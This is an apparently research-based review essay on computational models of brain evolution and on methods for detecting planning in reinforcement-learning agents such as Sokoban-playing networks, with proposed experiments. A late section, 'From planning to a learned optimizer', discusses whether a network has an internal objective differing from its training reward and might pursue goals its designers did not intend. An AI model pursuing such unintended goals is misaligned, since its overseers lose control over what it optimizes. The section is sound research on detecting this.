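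In conflicts between groups, selection favours collaborative ability unless s is greater than ln(n)/(n − 1), which is about 0.30 for groups of eight. In simulations with groups of that size, ability stayed low when s was 0.4 and rose when it was 0.2. Contests against nature select for more ability only if members already put in enough effort, which usually requires some ability. Gavrilets therefore proposes that people first learned to collaborate in fights with other groups and then used the same ability to hunt large animals. The limit on s falls from 0.46 for groups of four to 0.23 for groups of 12, so collaborative ability evolves less easily in bigger groups. This complicates the use of group size as a measure of social pressure.

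Conflict between groups favoured ability here but generally reduced brain size in the model by González-Forero and Gardner, because the two models make different assumptions. Their females form pairs in one well-mixed population, and freeloading on a partner's skill has no further penalty. In Gavrilets's model, a losing group may disappear along with its freeloaders. His trait is also useful only in groups, while theirs is a general skill that also helps individuals acting alone. Each result may be right under its own assumptions. Gavrilets's model contains no task that an individual faces alone, so it can't estimate an ecological share. It also doesn't represent cognition in general, and he notes that other formulas for group strength and for how much ability reduces fitness still need testing.

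### Learning from others, or alone

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* presents a third model, in which brains evolve to store useful knowledge. An agent's brain size limits how much knowledge it can hold. A brain with no knowledge in it carries a 25% risk of death at size 50 and is always fatal at size 100. Knowledge reduces the risk by an amount that depends on a parameter, λ. A high λ describes an environment where a little knowledge greatly reduces the risk, such as one with plenty of food for anyone who knows how to get it.

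In the model by Muthukrishna and colleagues, agents get knowledge by trial and error or by copying others. Trial and error works better with a larger brain, while copying depends on how much the other agent knows and how accurately that knowledge is passed on. The researchers started with 50 groups of 10 agents that learned only by trial and error, and ran the simulation for 200,000 generations under many combinations of settings.

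Most combinations produced agents that relied mainly on their own learning. Some of these agents still evolved larger brains, especially where knowledge brought high returns. Basava and colleagues later named this route the "Asocial Brain Hypothesis" and tested it on cephalopods, though they note that other models could predict the same pattern. Fewer combinations favoured copying. A few of those led to a feedback loop in which knowledge supported larger groups, larger groups held more knowledge to copy, and both favoured larger brains.

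Muthukrishna and colleagues then treated each simulated population as a species and calculated correlations like those that biologists report:

| Correlation of brain size with | Mainly social learners | Mainly solitary learners |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Amount of social learning | 0.72 | −0.23 |

In the model, brain size and group size were correlated even among solitary learners, because knowledge let the environment support more agents. No agent needed a larger brain to keep track of relationships. A correlation between brain size and group size across real species is therefore weak evidence that social life made brains grow.

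This model also casts doubt on dividing the brain into social and ecological shares. Agents may copy knowledge about food from each other, so the social and ecological contributions depend on each other. When two factors interact, there is no single correct way to divide the total between them, as in the factorial example where two laboratories together claimed 70 points of a 40-point rise.

### How far to trust the shares

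The 60/30/10 result also depends on several settings that nobody has measured well, such as the energy that learning uses. González-Forero and Gardner used values that made brain and body growth match human data when all challenges were ecological, and kept them fixed as they varied the mix. This biased the comparison towards mostly ecological mixes. Refitting the settings for each mix would be fairer and might favour a different one.

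González-Forero and Gardner also chose three independent percentages (the fourth follows because all four add up to 100%) by comparing the results with two numbers, adult brain and body mass. Two numbers generally can't determine three unknowns, so quite different mixes may fit almost equally well. To see how far each share could vary, they changed one social share at a time and adjusted the ecological share to compensate. This would miss good fits that require changing several social shares together.

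Some versions of the model can't separate the two kinds of competition at all. González-Forero and Gardner combined the two competence formulas with three rules for how partners' skills combine, which makes six versions. In one of these, partners' skills multiply and competence follows the power formula. A female with skill x and a partner with skill y, facing two rivals with skill y, then has a success rate of

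(xy)^γ / [(xy)^γ + (yy)^γ] = x^γ / (x^γ + y^γ)

Her partner's skill cancels out, leaving the formula for competition between two individuals. It also cancels out in the version that adds partners' skills and uses the exponential formula. In these two versions, no data on brains or bodies could show which kind of competition people faced. The version that best fits humans doesn't have this problem, but choosing it already assumes something about how people combine their skills.

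The method also excludes combinations of competition and cooperation that produced arms races or cycles in brain size, because it requires a stable endpoint. This is a serious limitation in a test of social hypotheses, many of which rely on arms races. However, the arms races that González-Forero and Gardner describe did not lead to large, stable brains.

The model is not flexible enough to fit every species, since no mix closely reproduced the brains and bodies of *Homo floresiensis*, *Homo naledi* or *Australopithecus afarensis*. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles now recommend comparing many models systematically, using growth during life as well as adult size. The 2024 version makes such a comparison practical because a run takes three or four minutes instead of three or four days. As of 2025, they had not made it.

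Brain mass would still not measure planning. Skill in the model is an amount of stored information, estimated at 3.92 terabytes for an adult human. Fixed routines therefore count the same as an ability to compare possible futures if both take up the same amount of information and bring in the same energy.

### What agent experiments could supply

Artificial agents could help by measuring the curves that these models have to assume. For challenges against nature, the success formula can be rearranged so that the odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal competence divided by difficulty. An experimenter can train networks of several sizes on the same solitary task and see how the odds change. With the power formula, each doubling of skill multiplies the odds by the same amount. With the exponential formula, each added unit does. If network size stands in for skill, the results might look like one of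 these imaginary columns:

| Network size | Success, power formula | Success, exponential formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 67% |
| 8 | 67% | 97% |

Results from the two smallest networks can't distinguish the formulas, so the experiment needs a wide range of network sizes. It should also use several tasks, since the curve may depend more on the task than on the network.

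Pairing agents of different sizes could show how partners' skills combine. Suppose a small agent has a skill of 4 and a large one a skill of 9. Their combined skill is 13 if skills add, 36 if they multiply, and 6 if the pair's skill is the geometric mean. The experimenter can estimate the combined skill by finding the solitary agent that does equally well on the same task. If the true rule is closer to addition than to the geometric mean, the model understates how much an individual gains by improving her own skill in a pair.

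Researchers could also use agents to test the inference itself. One researcher evolves agents in a world with a known mix of the four challenges and a fitness penalty for larger networks. A second researcher, given only the final network sizes and the penalties, fits a model to estimate the mix. If several mixes fit equally well, or the best fit is wrong even though the penalties are known exactly, we should have little confidence in the human percentages.

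## Measuring whether an agent plans

Most of the experiments described so far measured how well agents scored, how large their networks grew or how complex their programs became. None of these measures shows whether an agent plans. The simulated prey in Mugan and MacIver's study, for example, survived in open terrain about as often when they followed habits as when they planned, and the Avida programs that computed EQU were complex but could not look ahead.

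Success on new levels is also weak evidence that an agent plans. *Procedural generalization by planning with self-supervised world models* identifies three sources of generalization in MuZero, an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. They are planning, the way the agent learns to represent what it observes, and the variety of its training data. The last two could also help an agent that never plans.

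Sokoban, a puzzle game, shows how little scores and network size reveal. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a small walled grid. It can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained several kinds of network on this game for a billion steps:

| Network | Planning machinery built in | Parameters | New levels solved |
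|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 2.0 million | 99% |
| ResNet | None | 52.6 million | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 2.1 million | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves with a learned model | 7.8 million | 84% |
| Fully connected LSTM | None | 2.2 million | 74% |
| Value Iteration Network | Layers that imitate a planning algorithm | 0.06 million | 56% |

Both networks with built-in planning solved fewer levels than three networks without it. The ResNet had about 26 times as many parameters as the DRC and solved slightly fewer levels. Any of the networks without built-in planning may have learned to plan during training, but we can't tell from the scores which ones did.

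### Behavioural tests

Guez and colleagues judged planning by its effects on behaviour. They asked whether a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly should count as planning even if it contains no explicit look-ahead. On their view, a planner should cope with new layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better when it has more time to compute. The last property is the most useful for telling planning from habit, because extra time doesn't improve a stored routine.

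#### Extra thinking time

The DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) keeps a small memory for each square of the board and updates it several times before each move. Each update is called a "tick". The version in the table has three layers of memory and runs three ticks per move. Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more ticks but no new information. This raised the DRC's success on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. A fully connected LSTM, which also has memory but doesn't tie it to squares, showed no such gain.

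Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found why idle steps help. The agent could solve some levels only if it first took six idle steps. Without them, it pushed the first box onto a target about four moves too early, which often kept it from solving the rest of the level.

An agent can plan and still gain nothing from idle steps. A ResNet carries no memory from one step to the next, so it does the same computation however long it waits. Other agents may already be giving themselves extra time to compute. The DRC often walked in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduced its reward. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced it to stay idle for the first six steps, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with the same number of idle steps, the agent then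 followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Experimenters who use this test should therefore also count the steps that agents spend going in circles.

The gain can also change during training. On medium levels it appeared within the first 70 million steps and later shrank slightly, perhaps because the agent had become better at deciding when to wait. Comparing two groups of agents at a single point in training could therefore rank them wrongly.

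#### Levels where the greedy move is fatal

Extra time might help an agent merely because information takes several ticks to travel across the board, so a better test of planning uses levels where the obvious move is a mistake. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built 200 levels with a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which contains another box and target. A DRC agent solved none of these levels when it had to move at once, but it solved the vast majority when given a few idle steps first.

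In a related set of levels, Bush and colleagues varied the length of the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no idle steps when the corridor was two squares long, the shortest length, but three when it was 14 squares long. One would expect this from a process that works backward from the far end of the corridor. An experimenter who tested the agent only without idle steps would have concluded that it couldn't look ahead.

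#### Blocking a route

Another test is to add a wall after the agent has started. Bush and colleagues show five examples in which the agent's internal plan, which they read from its memory, switched to a detour. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only three of five examples. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. These examples don't establish how often the plan adapts.

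A purely reactive agent can also get around a wall once it gets there. To distinguish it from an agent that plans, the experimenter can put the new wall far along a route that branches near the start. The planning agent should turn off at the branch, while the reactive one will walk up to the wall first.

### What happened with fewer training levels

Guez and colleagues also varied the number of training levels. They trained a large DRC and a small one on 900,000, 10,000 or 1,000 Sokoban levels and tested them all on the same new levels. The small DRC, which had a single layer and ran one tick per move, had only about 300,000 fewer parameters than the large one but did about a third as much computation.

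With 10,000 training levels, the small network's success rate was 33.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For the large network, the gap was only 6.5 points. The large network therefore memorized less, though it did more computation with nearly the same number of parameters. It also handled extra boxes better. With seven boxes instead of the usual four, its success fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the small network. Guez and colleagues found a similar pattern in Boxworld, a game in which the agent must open locked boxes in the right order.

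Agents trained on 1,000 levels also solved a smaller share of their own training levels than agents trained on more levels. If they had simply memorized solutions, they should have done very well on those levels. Guez and colleagues think a large set helps because it contains many easy levels, which teach an agent enough to attempt the harder ones. A low score after training on few levels can therefore mean that the agent memorized solutions or that it never learned the game properly.

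Guez and colleagues measured only how many levels each agent solved in this sweep, which is often the kind of evidence people have in mind when they say that varied environments produce planning. Repeating the thinking-time test for each number of training levels would have come closer to showing whether variety made the agents plan more.

### Reading a plan from an agent's memory

Bush and colleagues examined the internals of a DRC agent with three layers that ran three ticks per move and had trained for 250 million steps on the full set of 900,000 levels. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences and acted on them.

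#### Choosing what to look for

They expected a plan in Sokoban to consist of many small facts about individual squares. They defined two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square.

Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent later does, so the experimenters let it finish the level and then labelled every square at every earlier step. If the agent pushes a box off a square to the right on move 12, the square's box push direction is "right" until then, unless the agent pushes another box off it sooner.

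#### Training a probe for each square

In each layer, the agent's memory holds 32 numbers for every square. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each possible value:

score for value k = w_k · g

where g is the list of 32 numbers and w_k is the list of weights for value k. The highest score is the probe's answer. With five values, the probe has only 160 weights, and it uses the same ones at every square. Such a small probe can't work out a Sokoban solution by itself, so if it predicts the agent's later moves well, most of the work must have happened in the network.

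Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. They used the macro F1 score instead of simple accuracy. For each value, F1 combines precision P (the share of the probe's answers of that value that are right) with recall R (the share of true cases that the probe finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five values. Suppose 90% of squares have the value "never". A probe that always predicts "never" is 90% accurate, but its F1 is about 0.95 for "never" and 0 for each of the four directions, so its macro F1 is only 0.19.

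Probes trained on the agent's memory did far better than baseline probes trained on the raw picture of the board. Letting the probes also see neighbouring squares helped the baseline probes considerably but helped the memory probes only a little, which suggests that the memory at each square already contains most of what a probe needs.

Taufeeque and colleagues report that similar probes had F1 scores of 86.4% for box directions and 72.3% for agent directions on the hardest set of levels. The box probe also correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves up to 50 steps ahead.

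#### Watching the plan form

Probing an agent's memory at a single moment doesn't show where its plan came from, so Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps and probed its memory at each of the 15 ticks. Averaged over 1,000 episodes, the probes' scores rose over the ticks, so the plan in memory came closer to what the agent eventually did.

They also drew the predicted directions as arrows on the board. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and several often grew at once. In some levels, the first plan sent a box through a corridor that the agent could not use, and the arrows then switched to a longer route. In others, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then changed the target for one.

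These revisions are the study's best evidence that the agent evaluates its plans. An increase in F1 could come from information spreading slowly across the game board, but that alone doesn't explain why a complete route disappears and a longer one replaces it. But the evidence is qualitative, and most of it comes from levels the researchers designed to make plans easy to see.

#### Changing the plan

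A network may contain information that it never uses. To find out whether the agent used the plan, Bush and colleagues rewrote it by adding a probe's weights to the memory of a chosen square:

new g = g + w_k

In a simplified example with two numbers per square, the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 3) for "never", and the memory is (2, −1). The scores are 2 for "right" and −3 for "never", so the probe outputs "right". Adding the weights for "never" changes the memory to (2, 2) and the scores to 2 and 6, so the probe now outputs "never". This edit changes the probe's output by construction, and the experiment tests whether it also changes the agent's behaviour.

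The researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers wrote "never" on the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated it with random weights of similar overall size.

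| Layer altered | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe weights worked much better than random weights in every case. But for the agent's path, the results with random weights had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across only five sets, so some of those sets must have worked quite often. A study that compares training conditions should use many more random sets.

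A damaged agent might also take a longer route by accident. Bush and colleagues found better evidence against this explanation in the corridor levels, where the greedy move is fatal. Writing in the right step let the agent solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed when given no thinking time, and damage rarely makes an agent better at a puzzle.

They also followed the agent through its first 50 million training steps. The plan became readable at about the time the agent began to benefit from idle steps. This fits their account, but many abilities improve together early in training, so the timing is weaker evidence than the interventions.

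### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the interventions on standard hard levels, trying to change the direction of a single move, and got more mixed results. The box probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases, or 82.5% if success with any of the three alternative directions counts. For the agent probe, the figures were 7.1% and 20.7%. These results aren't directly comparable with those in the table above, because Bush and colleagues altered whole routes on levels with a ready alternative. They do show that a probe can predict an agent's moves well, with an F1 of 72.3% in this case, but give little control over them.

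Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, explained much of the gap by looking at the memory directly. Each of the three layers has 32 numbers at every square, and each number belongs to a channel that covers the whole board, so there are 96 channels in total. They found that many channels represent a direction of movement. A high value at a square means that a box there (or the agent, in some channels) will move in that direction. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, and changing the agent channels did so in 53.2%. They think the earlier probes had less control because those probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

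They then traced the connections between channels and found this process:

1. The picture of the board activates short pieces of path next to boxes and targets.
2. At each tick, the pieces grow by a few squares, forward from boxes and backward from targets. They continue straight ahead more readily than they turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop the growth.
4. Negative values at a dead end spread back along the path and erase it, so another path can grow.
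5. Where two directions compete at the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally the network settled on one route within a few moves, but when they removed the connections between the two routes' channels, both channels stayed active. They also erased the information that channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing this information from the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing it from the other 37 reduced the share by 10.5%. Erasing it from a random 37 of the path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference. The main features of the process also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

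The 2024 version of the agent, with an output stage modified for larger boards, solved every long zigzag level up to 15 by 15 squares but none from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it waited. In 2025 the researchers strengthened the connections that extend paths by a factor of 1.4, and the agent then solved a 40 by 40 level. The failure therefore seems to come at least partly from long paths fading before they are complete. The network's planning is tuned to the board size used in training, so a test on much larger levels could fail to detect it.

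### Controls for comparing training conditions

These studies show how to find planning in one kind of agent, but not which training conditions produce it. Guez and colleagues varied the number of levels but did not probe for plans. Bush and colleagues and Taufeeque and colleagues both probed Sokoban agents that had trained on the full 900,000 levels with no other agents present. Bush and colleagues also report preliminary probing in a version of Pac-Man, where ghosts chase the player, but they did not compare different kinds of opponent. They leave the effect of training factors, such as the dynamics of the environment, to future work.

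Comparing probes across conditions raises a problem that doesn't arise with a single agent. The probes predict each agent's own behaviour, and some agents are simply more predictable than others. Suppose an experimenter gets these imaginary macro F1 scores on the same test levels:

| Agents trained on | Probe on trained network | Probe on untrained network | Probe on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
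| 1 level | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 levels | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Training raised F1 by 0.30 over an untrained network for agents trained on 10,000 levels, but by only 0.05 for agents trained on one level. The one-level agents have the higher F1 in the first column, but their moves are easy to predict from the board, perhaps because they always walk along the walls. A difference in F1 doesn't mean quite the same thing at different points on the scale, so these gains justify further investigation but don't measure how much each group plans.

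**Untrained networks.** Even with random connections, a network like the DRC mixes information from different parts of the board, which may help a probe. An untrained agent moves more or less at random, so predicting its future would be nearly impossible, and the control would be too easy to beat. The experimenter should instead let the trained agent play, feed the same boards into an untrained copy of the network, and train a probe on that copy to predict the trained agent's moves. The random weights that Bush and colleagues used were a control for their interventions and don't serve this purpose.

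If one group is tested on easier levels, its plans will be shorter and easier to read. Using the same levels for every group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because an agent that soon gets stuck leaves most squares with the value "never". It helps to report results both for all test levels and for those that agents from every condition solved, although the second set will contain more easy levels.

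Every condition needs probes with the same number of inputs, trained on the same amount of data. The agents' networks should also run for the same number of ticks. Each agent needs its own newly trained probe, because two networks can store the same concept in different places.

A claim about training conditions requires many separately trained agents in each condition. Bush and colleagues trained five probes for each layer of one agent, which shows how much the results vary between probes but not between agents. For comparing conditions, training one probe on each of ten agents would be more informative than training ten probes on one agent.

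**Causal intervention.** A group should not count as planning just because its plans are readable, since intervening with the agent probe gave only weak control on hard levels. The experimenter should try several intervention strengths for each agent, because Bush and colleagues found that weak interventions had little effect and very strong ones disrupted the network. The best strength may also differ between conditions.

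Two checks would show whether the whole procedure works. An experimenter can first confirm that her method finds plans in the trained networks that Taufeeque and colleagues have released. She can also train a network to imitate a simple reactive controller. If the method finds planning in that network too, it is measuring predictable behaviour rather than planning.

A negative probe result does not rule out planning, because linear probes detect only concepts that the experimenter chose and that the agent encodes linearly. If the probes fail but the agent does well on levels where the greedy move is fatal, it may be planning with concepts that the experimenter hasn't thought of.

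### Other agents' moves and goals

The same methods can show what an agent represents about other agents. If two agents share a grid, a probe on one could decode the direction in which the other will next enter each square. A second probe could decode which of two food sites the other agent will visit. The labels again come from letting the game finish and checking what the other agent did.

The raw-input control matters even more here, because an agent's destination is easy to predict when it is one step from the food. Experimenters should report separate scores for predictions made two, five and ten steps ahead. Opponents also differ in how predictable they are, so agents trained against a frozen opponent and agents trained against a co-adapting one should face the same panel of unfamiliar opponents when they are probed.

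A successful probe, like Zhang and colleagues' probe for a partner's level of training, shows only that the network holds information about the other agent. A network might predict the other agent's moves but never use the prediction, or use it only in a fixed response, such as going wherever the other agent isn't going. Planning requires the agent to combine the prediction with the consequences of its own options.

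A small test can separate these possibilities. Suppose a large food site lies to the north, another to the south and a small one to the west. Whoever reaches a site first takes all its food, and the rival is closer to both large sites. A wall sometimes blocks the southern route some distance from the start.

| Rival's destination | Southern route | Fixed response: avoid the rival | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
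| North | Open | South | South |
| North | Blocked | South | West |
| South | Open | North | North |
| South | Blocked | North | North |

The experimenter starts with a rival that appears to be heading south. She then changes the agent's prediction from "south" to "north" without changing anything on the board. If the agent ignores the prediction, it will still go north. If it has a fixed response to the prediction, it will go south even when the southern route is blocked. An agent that plans with the prediction should go south when that route is open and west when it is blocked.

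An agent could also learn a separate response for each row of this table, so test layouts should put the wall in places where it never was in training. Probes for the agent's route can provide further evidence of planning if they detect a path towards the southern site that appears and then disappears before the agent's first move.

The experimenter can also make the opposite change, rewriting the agent's own route and checking its prediction of where the rival will go. The prediction should change if the rival reacts to what the agent does, and stay the same if the rival follows a fixed routine. An agent that passes both tests represents how its own choices affect the rival, the ability that many versions of the social hypothesis are about.

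### From planning to a learned optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer requires a search guided by an internal objective. An agent can hold a plan in memory and act on it without meeting this definition, because the plan could come from a process that builds a single route and never compares it with another.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues did not find that kind of search in the DRC, but they had low confidence in this result. They could not find a value attached to each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level required did not match the amount of work a standard search algorithm needed to solve it. By 2025 they had traced how routes grow, compete and disappear, and concluded that the network is a learned optimizer that acts in an environment. They present it as showing that such networks exist.

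There is a reasonable case that the network searches, since it develops alternative pieces of path, erases those that hit obstacles and lets one suppress the others. The case that it has an internal objective is weaker. During training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the values in its path channels don't reflect the length of a route. The network usually selects shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. The network therefore selects routes by a standard that differs from the training reward. Much of that standard lies in the connections that make paths grow, not in a separate store of goals, so whether it counts as a represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

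There is some evidence that the process is directed at connecting boxes to targets even when this earns no reward. Bush and colleagues tested their agent on levels where it was not on the board and could not move anything. Routes from boxes to targets still formed in its memory, though in some cases they later faded.

None of this shows that the agent would pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In training, the reward for placing a box always came from the targets, so the experiment couldn't show whether the agent aimed to reach targets or to earn reward. In the earlier example, where food always lay beside a lamp, an experimenter could separate such aims by moving the lamp away from the food. To show that it was planning to reach the lamp and not just walking there out of habit, the agent would have to find its way there through unfamiliar layouts, take a detour when a wall appears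 and avoid greedy moves that would cut it off from the lamp.

An intervention could test the agent's objective more directly. Eight of the DRC's channels mainly store the locations of targets, boxes and the agent. An experimenter could write a false target into the target channels, at a square that looks empty on the board. If the agent's planned routes then extended towards that square and it pushed a box there, those channels would be supplying the goal for its planning. Running the same test on agents from different training conditions would show whether a pressure that makes planning more common also makes such goals more common. The planning tests alone cannot establish this.

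## Three experiments worth running

None of the studies described so far varied both the other agents and the surroundings and then checked whether the agents planned. The three experiments proposed below would do both, each with a different kind of agent.

| | Puzzle with opponents | Predators and shifting food | Games and puzzles for a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Small networks trained from scratch | Evolving programs in Avida | A language model with about 4 billion parameters |
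| What it would decide | Whether responsive opponents, more levels or both lead networks to plan | Whether the same pressures make selection favour looking ahead | Whether playing opponents teaches more general reasoning than solving puzzles alone |
| Runs | 180 | 600 | 51 |
| Approximate cost | 900 GPU-hours, or several thousand with a network that can learn to plan | 30,000 processor-hours, no GPUs | 10,200 GPU-hours |
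| Main risk | Agents trained on few levels play too badly to test | No population evolves to look ahead | The model's earlier training hides the effect |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the kind of chip used to train most neural networks. An experimenter with enough GPU-hours for only one of the three experiments should run the puzzle experiment, because methods for finding plans inside its agents already exist.

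### A puzzle with opponents

Two players play Sokoban on a small shared board, and whoever pushes a box onto a target gets a point. Bush and colleagues note that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. There is probably no quick rule that solves every level, so agents have a reason to look ahead.

The experiment has nine cells, combining three opponent conditions with 10, 1,000 or 100,000 training levels. The agent faces a replayed opponent, a co-adapting opponent, or moving obstacles that use up boxes as often as an opponent would.

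Leaving out frozen opponents saves three cells. But if agents then do better with replayed opponents than with obstacles, the cause could be either the presence of opponents or the way those opponents change over time.

#### What it would cost

Jha and colleagues trained agents at up to 10 million steps a minute on one GPU. Their program is fast because everything runs on that GPU, from creating the kitchens to updating the network. At that rate, 3 billion steps take 300 minutes, or 5 hours. With 20 separately trained agents in each cell, the total is

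9 cells × 20 agents × 5 hours = 900 GPU-hours.

The runs would take less than four days on ten GPUs. The co-adapting runs have to come first because the replayed runs use recordings from them.

The actual figure will probably be higher. In self-play, one network controls both players, but a co-adapting opponent here needs a second network that also learns. The choice of network matters even more. The DRC, which can learn to plan in Sokoban, updates three layers of memory three times before every move. Most of these nine updates have to wait for an earlier one, and training has to work back through them in order, so a GPU can't save time by doing them all at once.

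If the DRC made training ten times slower, training every agent for 3 billion steps would take 9,000 GPU-hours. The agents may not need that many steps. Bush and colleagues trained their agent for 250 million, and 180 runs of that length would take 750 GPU-hours at the slower speed. But their agent learned alone, and agents that face changing opponents may need longer. A billion steps each would take 3,000 GPU-hours. The tenfold slowdown is a guess, so the experimenter should time a short run with the complete setup before deciding how many agents to train.

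#### How to test the agents

Every trained agent plays alone on the same held-out levels, including some where the greedy move is fatal. The experimenter trains a probe for each agent, uses it to rewrite the agent's planned route, and measures how often the agent takes the new route. The agent's planning score is that rate minus the rate when the rewrite uses random weights instead of the probe's. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the score is 50 points.

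Extra thinking time would be a poor main measure here. An agent that stands still loses boxes to its opponent, so it may have learned never to wait, even if it plans. A board without opponents may also be unfamiliar to agents trained among them. Making one training game in ten solitary, in every cell, is safer than letting agents practise alone just before the test, which could do harm. When Jha and colleagues gave agents trained in many kitchens another 100 million steps in a single kitchen, the agents became worse at cooking in new ones.

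Agents trained on 10 levels may fail nearly all the held-out puzzles, which would leave open whether they can plan on boards they understand. So the experimenter should also test every agent on its own training levels with one wall moved. If the 10-level agents change their routes before they reach the wall, they can plan but can't apply the skill to new puzzles.

### Predators and shifting food in Avida

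The second proposed experiment would test whether natural selection, working on random mutations, favours looking ahead under similar pressures. Prey evolve either without predators or with predators that are frozen, replayed or co-adapting. Each of these four conditions is run with three settings for how predictably the food moves, giving 12 cells.

Suppose that food grows in one of four patches arranged in a ring. When it moves, it goes to the next patch clockwise with probability q, and otherwise to any of the other three patches at random. A prey that always expects a clockwise move is right with probability

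q + (1 − q)/3,

which is 33% when q is 0, 67% when q is 0.5 and 100% when q is 1. A fixed routine works well at the last setting and badly at the first.

The amount of food has to stay the same across settings. *Digital Evolution for Ecology Research* describes Avida experiments in which resource supply alone affected how likely populations were to evolve complex traits. The food should also move several times in each lifetime, or no individual can use the pattern. Generations in the experiment by Wagner and colleagues lasted about 100 time steps, so a move every 20 steps would be suitable.

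#### A test that requires looking ahead

A prey sees food behind a U-shaped barrier whose open side faces the prey. In half of the trials, the back of the U is closed. If the prey heads straight for the food, it walks into a dead end, and the food disappears before it can get out. To succeed, it has to set off around the barrier at once. In the other trials, the back of the U has a gap, and going straight is best. A prey that always goes straight, or always goes around, therefore chooses correctly half the time.

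A simple rule such as "go straight if there is a gap" would still work, so some trials should put a second barrier behind the gap. The prey must be able to see the whole layout from its starting point. All 12 groups should meet only straight barriers while they evolve, so that none has practised on the test.

The experimenter should test a random sample of prey from every population, not just the most common type. Zaman and colleagues traced the living hosts in each population back to their last common ancestor, which typically lived 3% of the way through runs with co-adapting parasites and 70% of the way through runs without parasites. Populations with co-adapting enemies can therefore contain lineages that separated long ago. Only one of these may have learned to look ahead, and testing only the most common type could miss it. Counting a population as successful whenever its best prey passes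 would instead favor more varied populations, because they get more chances. A fair rule might require at least a tenth of the sample to pass.

#### Risks and cost

The biggest risk is that no population passes. Looking ahead may need a much longer program than the hardest logic function in Avida. Before the main runs, the experimenter should write a program by hand that passes the test. If she can't, the prey's instructions may make such a program impossible, and a failure to evolve one would be uninformative. She can also reward easier steps, such as getting around a barrier after bumping into it, as long as she rewards them equally in all 12 cells.

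Recorded predators may die out, as many of the recorded parasites did. Zaman and colleagues expected this problem and started the frozen and replayed conditions with 1,500 parasites instead of 400, but that adds a difference between conditions. A better design would start every condition with the same number of predators and replace any that die out. Predators should also arrive early. In EcoSim, a digital-evolution platform built around predators and prey, predators introduced late in a run usually failed to establish themselves, even though the prey had never encountered predators.

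Predators can also change how much practice prey get at finding food. EcoSim prey that lived with predators spent much of their time escaping and foraged far less. Since the barrier test uses food, the experimenter should first check that prey from every cell are equally quick to approach food on open ground.

According to the same review, most digital-evolution systems get through 2,000 generations in less than an hour, which takes bacteria nearly a year. At that speed, the 19,500 generations in Wagner and colleagues' experiment would take about 10 hours. Worlds where organisms move and sense their surroundings are much slower, however. If they take five times as long, then 50 runs in each of 12 cells will need

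12 × 50 × 50 hours = 30,000 processor-hours.

With 500 ordinary processors, that is two and a half days.

### Games and puzzles for a language model

The last proposed experiment trains copies of one small language model in three ways. One group plays games against itself, another plays the same games against fixed opponents, and a third solves varied puzzles alone. All three learn from the same number of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. They then take the same test on unfamiliar tasks.

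#### What an existing comparison leaves open

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made part of this comparison in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write 26 new two-player games and added the three used by Liu and colleagues, for a total of 29 families of games. A larger model then played these games against itself or solved problems that were not games. Smaller models learned to imitate its written reasoning, with equal numbers of tokens from each source. The table shows the smaller models' average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning.

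| Model | Before training | Problems without games | Three games | 29 families of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 60.8% | 60.6% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
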